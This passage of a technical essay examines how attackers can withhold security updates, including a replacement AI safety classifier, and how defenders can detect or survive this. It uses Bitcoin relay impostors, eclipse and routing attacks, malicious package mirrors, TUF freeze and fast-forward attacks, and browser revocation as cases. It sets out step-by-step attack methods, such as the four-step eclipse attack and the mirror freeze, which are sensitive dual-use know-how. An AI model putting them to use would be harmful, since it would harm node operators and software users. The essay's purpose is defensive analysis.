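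Sjors Provoost, another developer, objected that delay does not limit spam, because senders will try again. They could also send their transactions straight to miners, which would favour the few large miners that offer this service. Protos' *Bitcoin dev proposes excommunication for OP_RETURN ‘garbageman’* names one such service, MARA Slipstream. Guida answered that higher costs reduce demand. If miners with 20% of the computing power accept a type of transaction, he expects it to cost five times as much or take five times as long. His estimate of the waiting time is right, since those miners would produce about one block in five, but the price depends on how much senders are willing to pay.

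Greg Maxwell, whose ideas Todd drew on, warned that a court could order the same kind of filtering against particular people. He argued that they would find it harder to evade than spammers do, because they have to spend the specific coins they own and can't just change a data format as spammers can. Guida doubted that any government could force all miners to comply, and said node operators could switch to Libre Relay if real censorship began.

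When Provoost asked what share of transactions Garbageman stopped, Guida said this would be hard to measure. As of October 2026 there seem to be no public figures on its effect or on how many nodes run it.

In October 2025, version 30 of Bitcoin Core greatly raised its default limit on OP_RETURN, a transaction field for arbitrary data, so ordinary nodes now forward many transactions that used to need Libre Relay. Opponents of such data have also tried to change the rules for blocks themselves through BIP-110, which would temporarily limit non-financial data (Faridi, 2026, *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*). The minority chain that adopted BIP-110 stalled, and in August 2026 its supporters were planning to revive the chain.

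### Eighty-five impostors for an even chance

Todd calculated how many impostors it takes to block a sending node that makes only outgoing connections. The node is cut off if each of its N preferred peers is either an impostor or a genuine node that impostors have isolated. If impostors make up a share q of the nodes with the flag, the probability is q^N, as for any random choice of peers. Todd estimated that there were about 15 genuine nodes.

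For an even chance against four peers, q⁴ = 0.5, so q = 0.841. With a impostors,

a / (a + 15) = 0.841, which gives a = 15 × 0.841 / 0.159 ≈ 79.

For eight peers, q = 0.917 and a ≈ 166. Todd's figures are 85 and 172 because he rounded the shares up to 85% and 92%. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that a node never chooses the same peer twice. Correcting for this gives 81 and 170, so his estimates are close enough.

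| Impostors among 15 genuine nodes | All of four peers are impostors | All of eight peers are impostors |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 85 | 52% | 27% |
| 172 | 72% | 51% |
| 1,485 | 96% | 92% |

To have an even chance of controlling all of a sender's preferred peers, an attacker needs about five impostors per genuine node if the sender has four such peers, and about 11 if it has eight. Libre Relay is vulnerable mainly because it has few genuine nodes. If it had 1,000, an attacker would need about 11,000 impostors to have the same chance against a sender with eight preferred peers.

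The size of the pool strongly affects an attacker's chance of supplying all of a node's peers. *Temporary increase in number of Tor addresses* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the number of Bitcoin nodes reachable through Tor, an anonymity network, rose from about 16,000 to 33,000 and then fell back within a day. Even if one party had run all 17,000 extra nodes, eight peers chosen at random from the 33,000 would all have belonged to it only 0.5% of the time. In Libre Relay's small pool, 172 impostors have an even chance of making up all eight peers.

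Defenders can use the same ratio. With four preferred peers, every genuine node they add forces the attacker to add five. Todd had already done something similar for an earlier flag, which marked nodes that let senders replace a pending transaction with one paying a higher fee. Knots nodes, probably by accident, set the flag without seeking out the peers that made it useful, and a genuine node often had only Knots nodes as its preferred peers. Todd fixed this by running about a dozen genuine nodes, each rented from a different hosting company.

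Provoost points out that Todd's calculation counts an attack as a success if only the sender's first attempt fails. If the sender draws a fresh set of peers each time, an attacker with an even chance of blocking each attempt blocks ten in a row about once in 1,000 cases. A transaction also has to reach only one willing miner, whereas a replacement classifier has to reach every operator. If each of 10,000 operators faced an even chance of isolation, about 5,000 would still have the faulty classifier after the first attempt.

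### Accepting incoming connections

A listening node, which accepts incoming connections, is harder to isolate because genuine nodes can connect to it even if impostors fill all four of its slots for preferred peers. Todd notes that a defender can connect to nearly all listening nodes at once and send transactions to each of them. To stop this, the attacker would have to fill the nodes' incoming slots or flood the nodes with traffic.

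The operator could benefit from this by letting the publisher's relays connect to its machine, but accepting connections from strangers also gives an attacker a way in.

Heilman, Kendler and colleagues (2015), in *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin’s Peer-to-Peer Network*, showed how. A Bitcoin node at the time made eight outgoing connections and accepted up to 117 incoming ones. It stored the addresses of peers it had connected to in a "tried" table and addresses it had only heard about in a "new" table. The attack had four steps:

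1. The attacker connects to the victim from many addresses, which fill the tried table and push out honest ones.
2. It sends the victim long lists of addresses where no node is running, which fill the new table.
3. When the victim restarts, it picks eight peers from its tables. The useless addresses don't answer, so it connects to the attacker's.
4. The attacker fills the victim's incoming places as well.

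Heilman and colleagues calculated that 4,600 machines with addresses in different ranges would eclipse a node at least 85% of the time, even under conditions that favour the victim. In tests on their own live nodes, 400 machines were enough. *Attacking Bitcoin* (2022) explains that an eclipsed node still rejects invalid blocks, but the attacker can hide valid ones and may lead it to accept a different branch of the blockchain.

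The third step is a problem for anyone distributing security updates, because installing one often requires a restart. An operator whose software remembers peers in this way could install one update and then be unable to receive the next.

### What Bitcoin changed

*Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) lists the countermeasures Bitcoin adopted. The address tables are larger, and each address has a fixed place, so an attacker gains nothing by submitting it repeatedly. Nodes choose among stored addresses at random instead of favouring recent ones. Before replacing an address in the tried table, a node tests the old one and keeps it if it still works. Nodes also make short "feeler" connections to test addresses from the new table, so that working ones can move to the tried table.

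These changes make the attack harder but do not rule it out. In April 2026 someone began flooding the network with addresses, much as in the attack's second step. Protos' *Somebody is flooding Bitcoin’s network with new IP addresses* reports that one monitor's daily count of different addresses rose from 30,000–60,000 to about 250,000 by early May. The flood might have a harmless cause, and it is not enough by itself to eclipse a node.

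According to Todd, a Bitcoin Core node that has received no block for 30 minutes also looks for a new peer by trying another stored address every ten minutes. If 90% of the stored addresses were malicious, it would need 44 attempts, or just over seven hours, for a 99% chance of finding an honest peer.

Bitcoin blocks arrive every ten minutes on average, so a node can treat a long silence as suspicious. Gaps of more than 30 minutes also occur by chance about seven times a day, but a false alarm only makes the node open an extra connection. In *Decentralized Lightweight Detection of Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin Clients*, Alangot, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2020) proposed checking for suspicious timestamps as well, because an attacker who invents an alternative branch usually has far less computing power than the rest of the network and produces blocks more slowly. If a publisher releases a classifier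 only once a year, the operator can't treat a long silence as suspicious unless the publisher also sends regular signed notices, such as one every hour.

### Attacks on internet routes

A node may be unable to reach its peers even if they are all honest. *Time-Dilation Attacks on the Lightning Network* (2020) summarises two studies of attackers who control part of the internet. One found that any network operator could isolate a significant portion of Bitcoin nodes by falsely claiming fewer than 100 IP address blocks as its own. Other networks can detect this because the false claims are public.

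The other paper found that a Tier-2 network, a large provider that carries traffic for smaller ones, could eclipse most reachable nodes without detection. The attacker can fill the victim's tables with addresses whose traffic already passes through its network, then answer in their place, so it does not need to announce false routes. The victim sees peers in many countries and address ranges, but all of the connections end at the attacker.

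An attacker who can eclipse a node may prefer to delay its data rather than cut it off, because a delay is harder to notice. Users of Lightning, a payment system built on Bitcoin, can lose money if they learn of a fraudulent transaction too late, so an attacker can steal from them just by delaying the blockchain data they receive. Delaying the operator's model files gives people more time to exploit the faulty classifier.

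### Finding out what a peer leaves out

A node can easily recognise peers that withhold blocks, because 80-byte headers prove which chain contains the most work. Transactions have no such standard, so Todd suggests using fees. Each node would add up the fees of the transactions it expects to fill the next two blocks and tell its peers the total. It would periodically replace whichever peer reported the lowest total. To guard against false totals, a node could request the transactions it lacks, which would take at most 64 MB for eight peers. An impostor that drops fee-paying transactions should have a lower total and eventually be replaced.

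Guida said that Garbageman's supporters would find ways around detection. For example, impostors could forward the disputed transactions while there are few of them and drop them only during a wave. But these impostors would be forwarding the transactions most of the time, so Todd's test would still have improved their behavior. The test is weaker against someone who wants to stop one particular transaction, because one missing fee barely changes the total.

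Todd also distinguishes between stopping a node from receiving information and stopping it from sending any. Garbageman targets senders, who cannot easily tell whether a peer has forwarded anything, while a receiver can judge a peer by what arrives. In the classifier example, the publisher may see eight peers accept the new file and never learn that all eight discarded it. The publisher could check by running a few test receivers elsewhere, with peers of their own.

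### Five ways to fill eight places

The operator can choose peers in several ways, and each depends on a different assumption.

| Policy | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random peers | A fair share of candidates are honest | The attacker adds identities or influences the list of candidates |
| Peers at different network operators | The attacker's machines are in a few networks | The attacker rents servers from many companies or controls the route |
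| Fixed trusted peers | Known relays stay honest and reachable | Attackers and governments know whom to block |
| Admission by identity or payment | Someone can check identities, or the price deters attackers | The authority makes mistakes, or the price drives volunteers away |
| Dropping peers that don't deliver | The operator knows what should have arrived | Peers behave well except with one file |

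As calculated earlier, eight random peers all fail the operator 43% of the time if 90% of candidates are malicious. Preferring relays that advertise safety updates can make an attack easier because anyone can set such a flag, although relays without it may not carry the classifier. If only 15 of 1,000 honest relays set the flag, an attacker needs about 166 impostors, instead of 11,000, for an even chance that all eight peers are malicious. The flag would be useful if the publisher signed it for each relay, which would make it a form of admission by identity.

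Choosing peers at different hosting companies is an easy improvement. If the attacker's machines are all at five companies and the operator takes no more than one peer from each company, at least three of the eight peers are honest, however many machines the attacker has. The attacker can respond by renting from more companies, which Todd's own dozen servers show is not difficult. Bitcoin Core already spreads its outgoing connections over different address ranges, but Todd doubts this is much of an obstacle.

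Trusted relays help more. If the operator reserves two places for relays run by unrelated organisations, each with a 5% chance of failing, and fills the other six at random, the chance that all eight fail is 0.05² × 0.9⁶, or about 0.13%. Todd similarly recommends connecting to people one knows personally, because people can judge each other's honesty better than software can. He notes that Bitcoin lacks a convenient way to recognise a friend's node when its address changes. Carvalho suggested looking up the current address by public key in BitTorrent's DHT. The friend's signature would prevent forgery, but malicious index nodes could still withhold the record, as they can in IPFS, so the operator should also keep the last address that worked.

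Requiring payment raises the attacker's costs but can also drive away honest relays. Suppose each relay must pay a $100 deposit. With 15 honest relays, an attacker would have to spend about $16,600 for an even chance of blocking an operator with eight peers. If the deposit drives away five honest relays, that cost falls to about $11,100. Checking identities avoids this problem, but someone has to do it, as LibreAGI's staff do for their members.

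Dropping peers can be combined with any of the other policies, and whether a peer delivers the file is a good test of whether to keep it. Once a signed notice has announced the replacement file, the operator can give each peer an hour to supply it before trying another. A peer can pass this test only by delivering the right file. The operator can later retry peers that may only have been slow. New candidates should come from a list included with the software, not from the existing peers.

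The operator could give two places to trusted relays, four to random peers at different companies, and the last two to newcomers on trial. This would not protect against a provider that controls the operator's only internet connection. For that, the operator needs a second connection through an unrelated provider, or must have someone deliver the 500 MB on a USB stick.

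## Withheld security updates and revocation notices

A Linux distribution is in much the same position as the classifier's publisher. It signs software packages, many of which fix security flaws, and often relies on outsiders to deliver them through mirrors, which are servers that copy its main repository. A mirror that withholds a fix leaves the machines it serves open to attack, much as a relay does when it withholds the replacement classifier.

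### An invented company with five official mirrors

Cappos, Samuel and colleagues (2008), in *A Look In the Mirror*, tested how hard it is for an attacker to become a mirror. They invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, gave it a website and a fictitious administrator, and rented a server for $200 a month. They offered the server to Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE, and all five added it to their official mirror lists. Samuel and Cappos (2009), in *Package managers still vulnerable*, say that none of the five required more than an email. The server was soon supplying thousands of machines, including government and military computers. The researchers sent these machines only genuine files and tested the attacks on their own systems.

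A package manager, the program that installs and updates software, starts by downloading a list of available packages with their versions and hashes. Some of the ten package managers in the study verified a signature on this list, but none limited how long the list remained valid. A mirror could therefore save the list from the day before a fix came out and keep serving it.

*Attacks on Package Managers*, a summary by University of Arizona researchers of their own work, illustrates a freeze with a Debian machine that has a flawed version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The machine asks for updates, receives the old list with its valid signature, and finds nothing newer than what it already has. The mirror could also serve a list from a year earlier, because most package managers did not compare a list's date with that of the last one they had seen. Most refused to downgrade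 an installed package, so the older list endangered only new installations, in which the machine would install an old version with a known flaw.

To estimate the damage, Cappos and colleagues recorded the requests to their CentOS mirror for 13 days and assumed that an attacker could exploit 25 outdated package versions. If the mirror could combine versions from different dates, it could compromise around 900 machines in that time. If a signed list forced it to offer all packages as they stood at one moment, the number fell below 500. Adding protection against outdated lists reduced it to zero. Across the different package managers, they estimated that a server costing $50 a week could compromise 150–1,500 machines a week, at 3 to 33 cents per machine.

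These figures are rough. The researchers chose the 25 versions at random, whereas an attacker would concentrate on popular packages and probably do better. But the log did not show whether a machine was installing a package or only updating one, so the 900 and 500 are upper bounds in that respect. They also don't measure how many machines a freeze would leave without fixes.

The distributions automatically checked that their mirrors were up to date. Cappos and colleagues argued, without testing it, that a mirror could easily recognise the checking server and send it current files while sending old ones to everyone else. Fedora made this easier by letting a mirror's administrator claim a range of internet addresses, so that machines in that range would use only that mirror. An attacker could claim the range of one target organisation, and any request from outside it would probably come from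 the checking server. For the same reason, a publisher who runs test receivers to check whether relays deliver the classifier has to make them look like those of ordinary operators.

### The list from the centre, the packages from anyone

openSUSE sent the package lists from its own servers and left only the packages to mirrors. A malicious mirror could refuse to supply a fix but could not hide its existence. An attacker on the network between the user and openSUSE still could, because the connection was not encrypted.

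Debian and Ubuntu instead provided security fixes through an official repository alongside the ordinary mirrors. If that repository was unreachable, the package manager skipped it and used only the mirrors, which could then serve outdated copies of the fixes. When openSUSE's central service failed, its users received no updates at all, but a mirror could not pass off old lists as new ones. Cappos and colleagues also found that popular tools for choosing a faster mirror removed the security repository from users' settings, so some people lost its protection.

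Debian's *Re* (2010), a reply to the paper on one of the project's mailing lists, argued that the package managers didn't need to change because a "proactive" user could detect a malicious mirror with debsecan, a program that lists the packages on a machine with known vulnerabilities. This idea is sound because the warning comes from a source other than the mirror. But it protects only people who run the program and read its output, and an operator's server has to detect a problem without anyone checking.

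### Four roles and their keys

Cappos and Samuel's findings led to The Update Framework (TUF), on which work began in late 2009. It divides the publisher's authority among four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

- The root file names the keys that clients should trust for every role, and how many of them must sign.
- The targets file lists the files that clients may install, with their hashes and sizes.
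- The snapshot file gives the current version number of every targets file, so a relay cannot combine lists from different dates.
- The timestamp file identifies the current snapshot. An automated process signs it again at short intervals, and it expires soon afterwards.

Every file also has an expiry date, and a version number that lets clients refuse a rollback.

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains why the timestamp is separate from the snapshot. Clients download the timestamp very often, so it should be small. The key that signs it also has to be on an online machine, where it is more likely to be stolen, and the separation lets the publisher keep the snapshot key offline.

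A role's threshold is the number of signatures it needs. Suppose the root role has five keys, held by different people, and a threshold of three. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that a thief gets at least three is about 1 in 13,000, compared with 1 in 50 for a single key. The publisher can also lose two keys and still sign. The risk is higher if one break-in can expose several keys, which is a good reason to keep them in different buildings.

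To replace root keys, the publisher issues a new root file with enough signatures to meet both the old threshold and the new one. A machine that has been off for two years can then check each root file in order against the one before it. Relays can also withhold a new root file, but only until the old one expires.

### A freeze from Monday to Tuesday

Suppose the classifier's publisher signs a new timestamp every hour, each valid for one day. At 10:00 on Monday it signs timestamp 240. At 10:30 it releases the replacement classifier, with a new targets file, snapshot 13 and timestamp 241. An attacker controls all the operator's relays and wants to hide the release.

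If the relays serve timestamp 239, the client rejects it as a rollback. If they deliver timestamp 241 but withhold snapshot 13, the client immediately detects that a newer snapshot exists. It also detects the new release if they deliver both files but withhold the targets file or the classifier. The relays can hide the release only by continuing to serve timestamp 240.

This works until 10:00 on Tuesday, when timestamp 240 expires and the client stops the update and reports a possible freeze. By then the operator has run the faulty classifier for almost 24 hours after the replacement's release. The operator still does not have the replacement and cannot tell from the alarm whether one exists.

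In The Update Framework's published workflow, a client that receives a timestamp with the same version number as its stored one ends the update without an error, before checking for expiry. A client that followed these steps exactly might therefore receive timestamp 240 for weeks without raising an alarm. Elsewhere the specification forbids clients to trust expired files, so a careful programmer would also check the stored timestamp's expiry date. VMware describes a test of the framework's reference client for a related case. The client must continue to use an expired timestamp to detect rollbacks, so that a machine that has not updated for a long time can still check new files against the last version it received.

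Expiry also depends on the operator's clock. An attacker who can set the clock back by a day can withhold an update or notice for another day, and a clock that runs fast causes false alarms. The specification lists a mode for machines with wrong clocks as an open question.

### What a thief can do with the timestamp key

*Signing is for the bad days* (2026) argues that a thief who takes the timestamp key gains very little, because this key cannot approve a new file or change a hash. The article is right about corruption, but its claim that a freeze stops working once the timestamps expire doesn't hold here, because the thief can sign new ones. If the thief also controls the relays, the client will keep receiving fresh timestamps for the old snapshot until the snapshot itself expires. If the publisher made snapshots valid for a year because the snapshot key is inconvenient to use, the client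 might not notice for months. The snapshot's expiry date therefore needs nearly as much thought as the timestamp's.

The thief can also misuse the version numbers, which is known in the framework as a fast-forward attack. The thief signs a timestamp numbered one million. Clients that accept it will reject the publisher's timestamp 242 as a rollback, so they miss every update even if all their relays are honest from then on. To recover, the publisher lists a new timestamp key in the root file. When a client detects the change, it deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot, so it can accept lower version numbers again.

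### Who uses the framework in 2026

The software company Flynn was the first to adopt the framework, in 2014, and Docker built it into a tool for signing container images in 2015. Sigstore uses it to distribute the keys for checking Sigstore signatures. Petrov (2026) describes the same use in a private Sigstore installation, where copying the trust settings to every environment by hand had become inconvenient. Uptane is a version for vehicles, and the threats listed in its standard include stopping updates from being installed. The reference software is still in active development, and PyPI (2026) lists version 7.0.1.

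Public package repositories have been slow to adopt The Update Framework (TUF). *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed it for PyPI, the main repository of Python packages. More than ten years later, EuroPython's *Its happening TUF joins PyPI Warehouse* (2024) reported that the plan was not yet in production, though new software had made it possible to start. In February 2026 the proposal was still marked "Accepted", whereas Python's developers normally mark finished proposals "Final".

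One reason may be that the benefit is hard to see. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regularly expiring signatures "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and says they address a fairly narrow threat. Someone has to keep the signing process running every day to guard against an attack that may never come. That could be a reasonable objection for a repository of programming libraries. It is weaker for safety classifiers, because someone who has found a way past the old version would want to freeze updates.

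As of October 2026, no model hub is publicly known to use the framework to distribute models. An operator who checks an OpenSSF signature through Sigstore benefits from the framework indirectly, but it protects only Sigstore's keys. Since OpenSSF signatures have no expiry date, a publisher could combine them with the framework by listing the model's files and its `model.sig` in a targets file. The operator would then have a lasting record of who signed the model and a daily confirmation that the model is still the latest version.

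### Browsers that carried on without an answer

A client that detects a freeze must still decide how to respond, and web browsers have long faced a similar choice. A website proves its identity with a certificate that can be valid for up to 398 days. If someone steals the site's private key, the issuing certificate authority can revoke the certificate, but this protects only users whose browsers learn of the revocation.

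For years, browsers used a protocol called OCSP to ask the issuing authority, during each visit to a site, whether the site's certificate had been revoked. If no answer came, they generally accepted the certificate anyway, a policy known as soft-fail. They did this because a fault at one authority would otherwise have made every site with its certificates unreachable.

Soft-fail checking gave little protection against attackers with stolen certificates. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker usually has to control the victim's connection, and can then also block the OCSP request. The browser treats the missing response as an ordinary fault and connects to the attacker's site.

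Each OCSP request also revealed to the authority which site the user was about to visit, and delayed the connection by a median of 100 milliseconds, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*. Mozilla's *Design of the CRLite Infrastructure* (2020) notes that by the end of 2020, Firefox was the only major browser that still checked every site's certificate. Chrome instead gave its users a short, hand-picked list of revoked certificates.

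### Sending the list before anyone needs it

With CRLite, Firefox checks certificates against a list stored on the user's machine instead of querying an OCSP server. The list is a compressed record of all revoked certificates that appear in the public certificate logs, and Firefox updates it every 12 hours. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 (April 2025). In Firefox 142 (August 2025), it planned to stop using OCSP for domain-validated certificates, for which the authority checks only who controls the domain name. An Android release followed later.

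Outside pressure may have contributed. *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* (Ristić, 2025) notes that Let's Encrypt, the authority that issues the most certificates, planned to end OCSP support in May 2025.

Mozilla compares the data that three approaches require:

| | CRLite | Chrome's list | All the authorities' full lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocations covered | All of about 4 million | 35,000, or about 1% | All |
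| Download | 300 kB a day on average | 600 kB a day | 300 MB for each complete update |
| Updates | Every 12 hours | Daily | No browser downloads them all daily |

It is important to cover all revocations because nobody can reliably tell which ones involve a security risk. About half have no stated reason, and Mozilla suspects that some certificate owners prefer not to mention a security problem.

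When the browser downloads the revocation list in advance, an attacker can no longer defeat the check by blocking a single request. Someone who controls a café's Wi-Fi for an hour cannot remove a list the browser downloaded that morning. But an attacker who controls the connection all the time can still block updates, so that the list never includes the newest revocations. Advance delivery therefore helps most against brief attacks. The operator with eight permanently malicious peers would still need an expiry date on the list to notice that it was out of date.

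A revocation list for models could be much simpler, because publishers withdraw far fewer files. The SHA-256 hashes of 1,000 revoked files take up 32 KB, so the publisher could send the complete list every day without special compression. The operator's software would check each model against the list when loading it. The framework's targets file would be a convenient place for this information, since it has room for additional data about each file. Deleting the faulty classifier from the targets file would stop new installations, but a program that only looks for newer files might leave the installed copy running.

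### Whether to stop the model

The Update Framework notifies the operator's software of a possible freeze and deliberately leaves the response to that software's developers. In one client library for the Rust programming language, documented on docs.rs, the choice is a single setting. The library refuses expired files when set to "Safe" and loads them when set to "Unsafe". The documentation warns against using "Unsafe" without a good reason, because it turns off the protection against old files.

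When timestamps for the classifier stop arriving, the operator can keep running it or shut it down, and either choice gives somebody a reason to withhold them. If the operator keeps it running, a person who knows how to get past a faulty classifier can keep it in use by blocking the replacement. If the operator shuts it down, a competitor or blackmailer can stop even a working classifier by blocking a timestamp file of a few hundred bytes.

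The better choice depends on the costs and on what the silence probably means. Let s be the cost of stopping the model for a day, h the expected harm from running it for a day without a fix it needs, and r the probability that such a fix exists, given that no timestamp has arrived. Stopping is worthwhile if

r · h > s

Suppose timestamps fail to arrive on about seven days a year (2% of days) for innocent reasons, and on one day in ten years because someone is hiding a fix. If innocent failures almost never coincide with a fix, r is about 0.1/7.4, or 1.4%. The operator should then stop running the model only if a day without the fix would do at least 74 times as much harm as a day without the model. Attackers who only want to shut the model down lower r further, because they block timestamps even when there is no fix to hide.

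Stopping the model is easiest to defend when the classifier guards against severe and irreversible harm, such as help with biological weapons, and users can manage without the model for a few days. If people depend on the service and a faulty classifier would do limited damage, it is easier to defend keeping the model running. For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages might put patients at risk by turning it off. Vehicles are an extreme case, since hardly anyone would accept a car that did not start because it could not reach the update server.

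The operator also has to distinguish an expired timestamp, which an attacker can cause at any time, from a signed notice that the classifier is faulty, which an attacker cannot forge. Once the notice arrives, r is practically 1, and the operator should stop if continuing is expected to do more harm than stopping. In the running example, the publisher has admitted the fault and announced the replacement, so this already applies to an operator who has seen the announcement.

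The operator could also limit the service without stopping it, by refusing all requests on the topics where the classifier matters most, restricting the model to registered users, or having people review doubtful requests. These measures are less disruptive than a complete stop and still reduce the harm from a missing fix. The operator could introduce them after six hours without a new timestamp and stop the service completely only after three days.

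A rule that stops the model automatically also gives the publisher the power to shut down every operator's copy. If 10,000 operators adopt the rule and the publisher's signing server is down for longer than a timestamp stays valid, all 10,000 models stop on the same day. A government could cause the same shutdown by ordering the publisher to stop signing. Some people would welcome a way to shut down dangerous models, but others choose open weights because nobody else can turn them off. The publisher cannot force operators to follow the rule, because they control their own machines and can disable the check.

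Longer validity makes accidental shutdowns less likely but gives attackers more time to hide updates. With a new timestamp every hour, a validity of one day lets everyone keep working through an outage of up to 23 hours. A validity of one week would cover more than six days, but it would also let relays hide a replacement for a week.

### A second channel for the timestamps

The operator can avoid much of this dilemma by receiving the timestamps through two independent channels. Cappos and colleagues similarly advised users in 2008 to check through multiple sources that the versions on offer were recent. Because the timestamps are signed, the operator can accept the highest valid version number from either channel without having to decide which one to trust.

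A second channel needs little capacity. In a compact format, a version number, an expiry date, a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature take up little more than 100 bytes, which fits in a single text message. Even if each timestamp were 1 KB, sending one to 10,000 operators every hour would take about 240 MB a day, compared with 5 TB to send them all the classifier once. The publisher could therefore serve the timestamps directly and use hourly notices over a gossip network as the other channel.

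If two channels each fail independently on 2% of days, both fail on only 0.04%, or about one day in seven years. The operator would therefore rarely have to stop by accident, and silence on both channels would be much stronger evidence of an attack than silence on one. If attackers managed to block both channels as often as they had blocked one, r would rise from 1.4% to 41%, and stopping would be worthwhile whenever the harm from an attack was more than about 2.5 times the harm from stopping. If they succeeded half as often, the ratio would be about 4.

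The two channels can also expose malicious peers. If a text message announces timestamp 241 and all eight peers still serve timestamp 240 several hours later, the operator knows they are out of date and can start replacing them without waiting for timestamp 240 to expire.

The channels should run through unrelated providers, such as an internet company and a separate mobile network. Even then, neither channel will carry new signed messages if the publisher's only signing server fails. The publisher could run two servers in different places, each with its own timestamp key, and treat a signature from either as valid. However, a thief could then steal the key from either server and use it alone to prolong a freeze.
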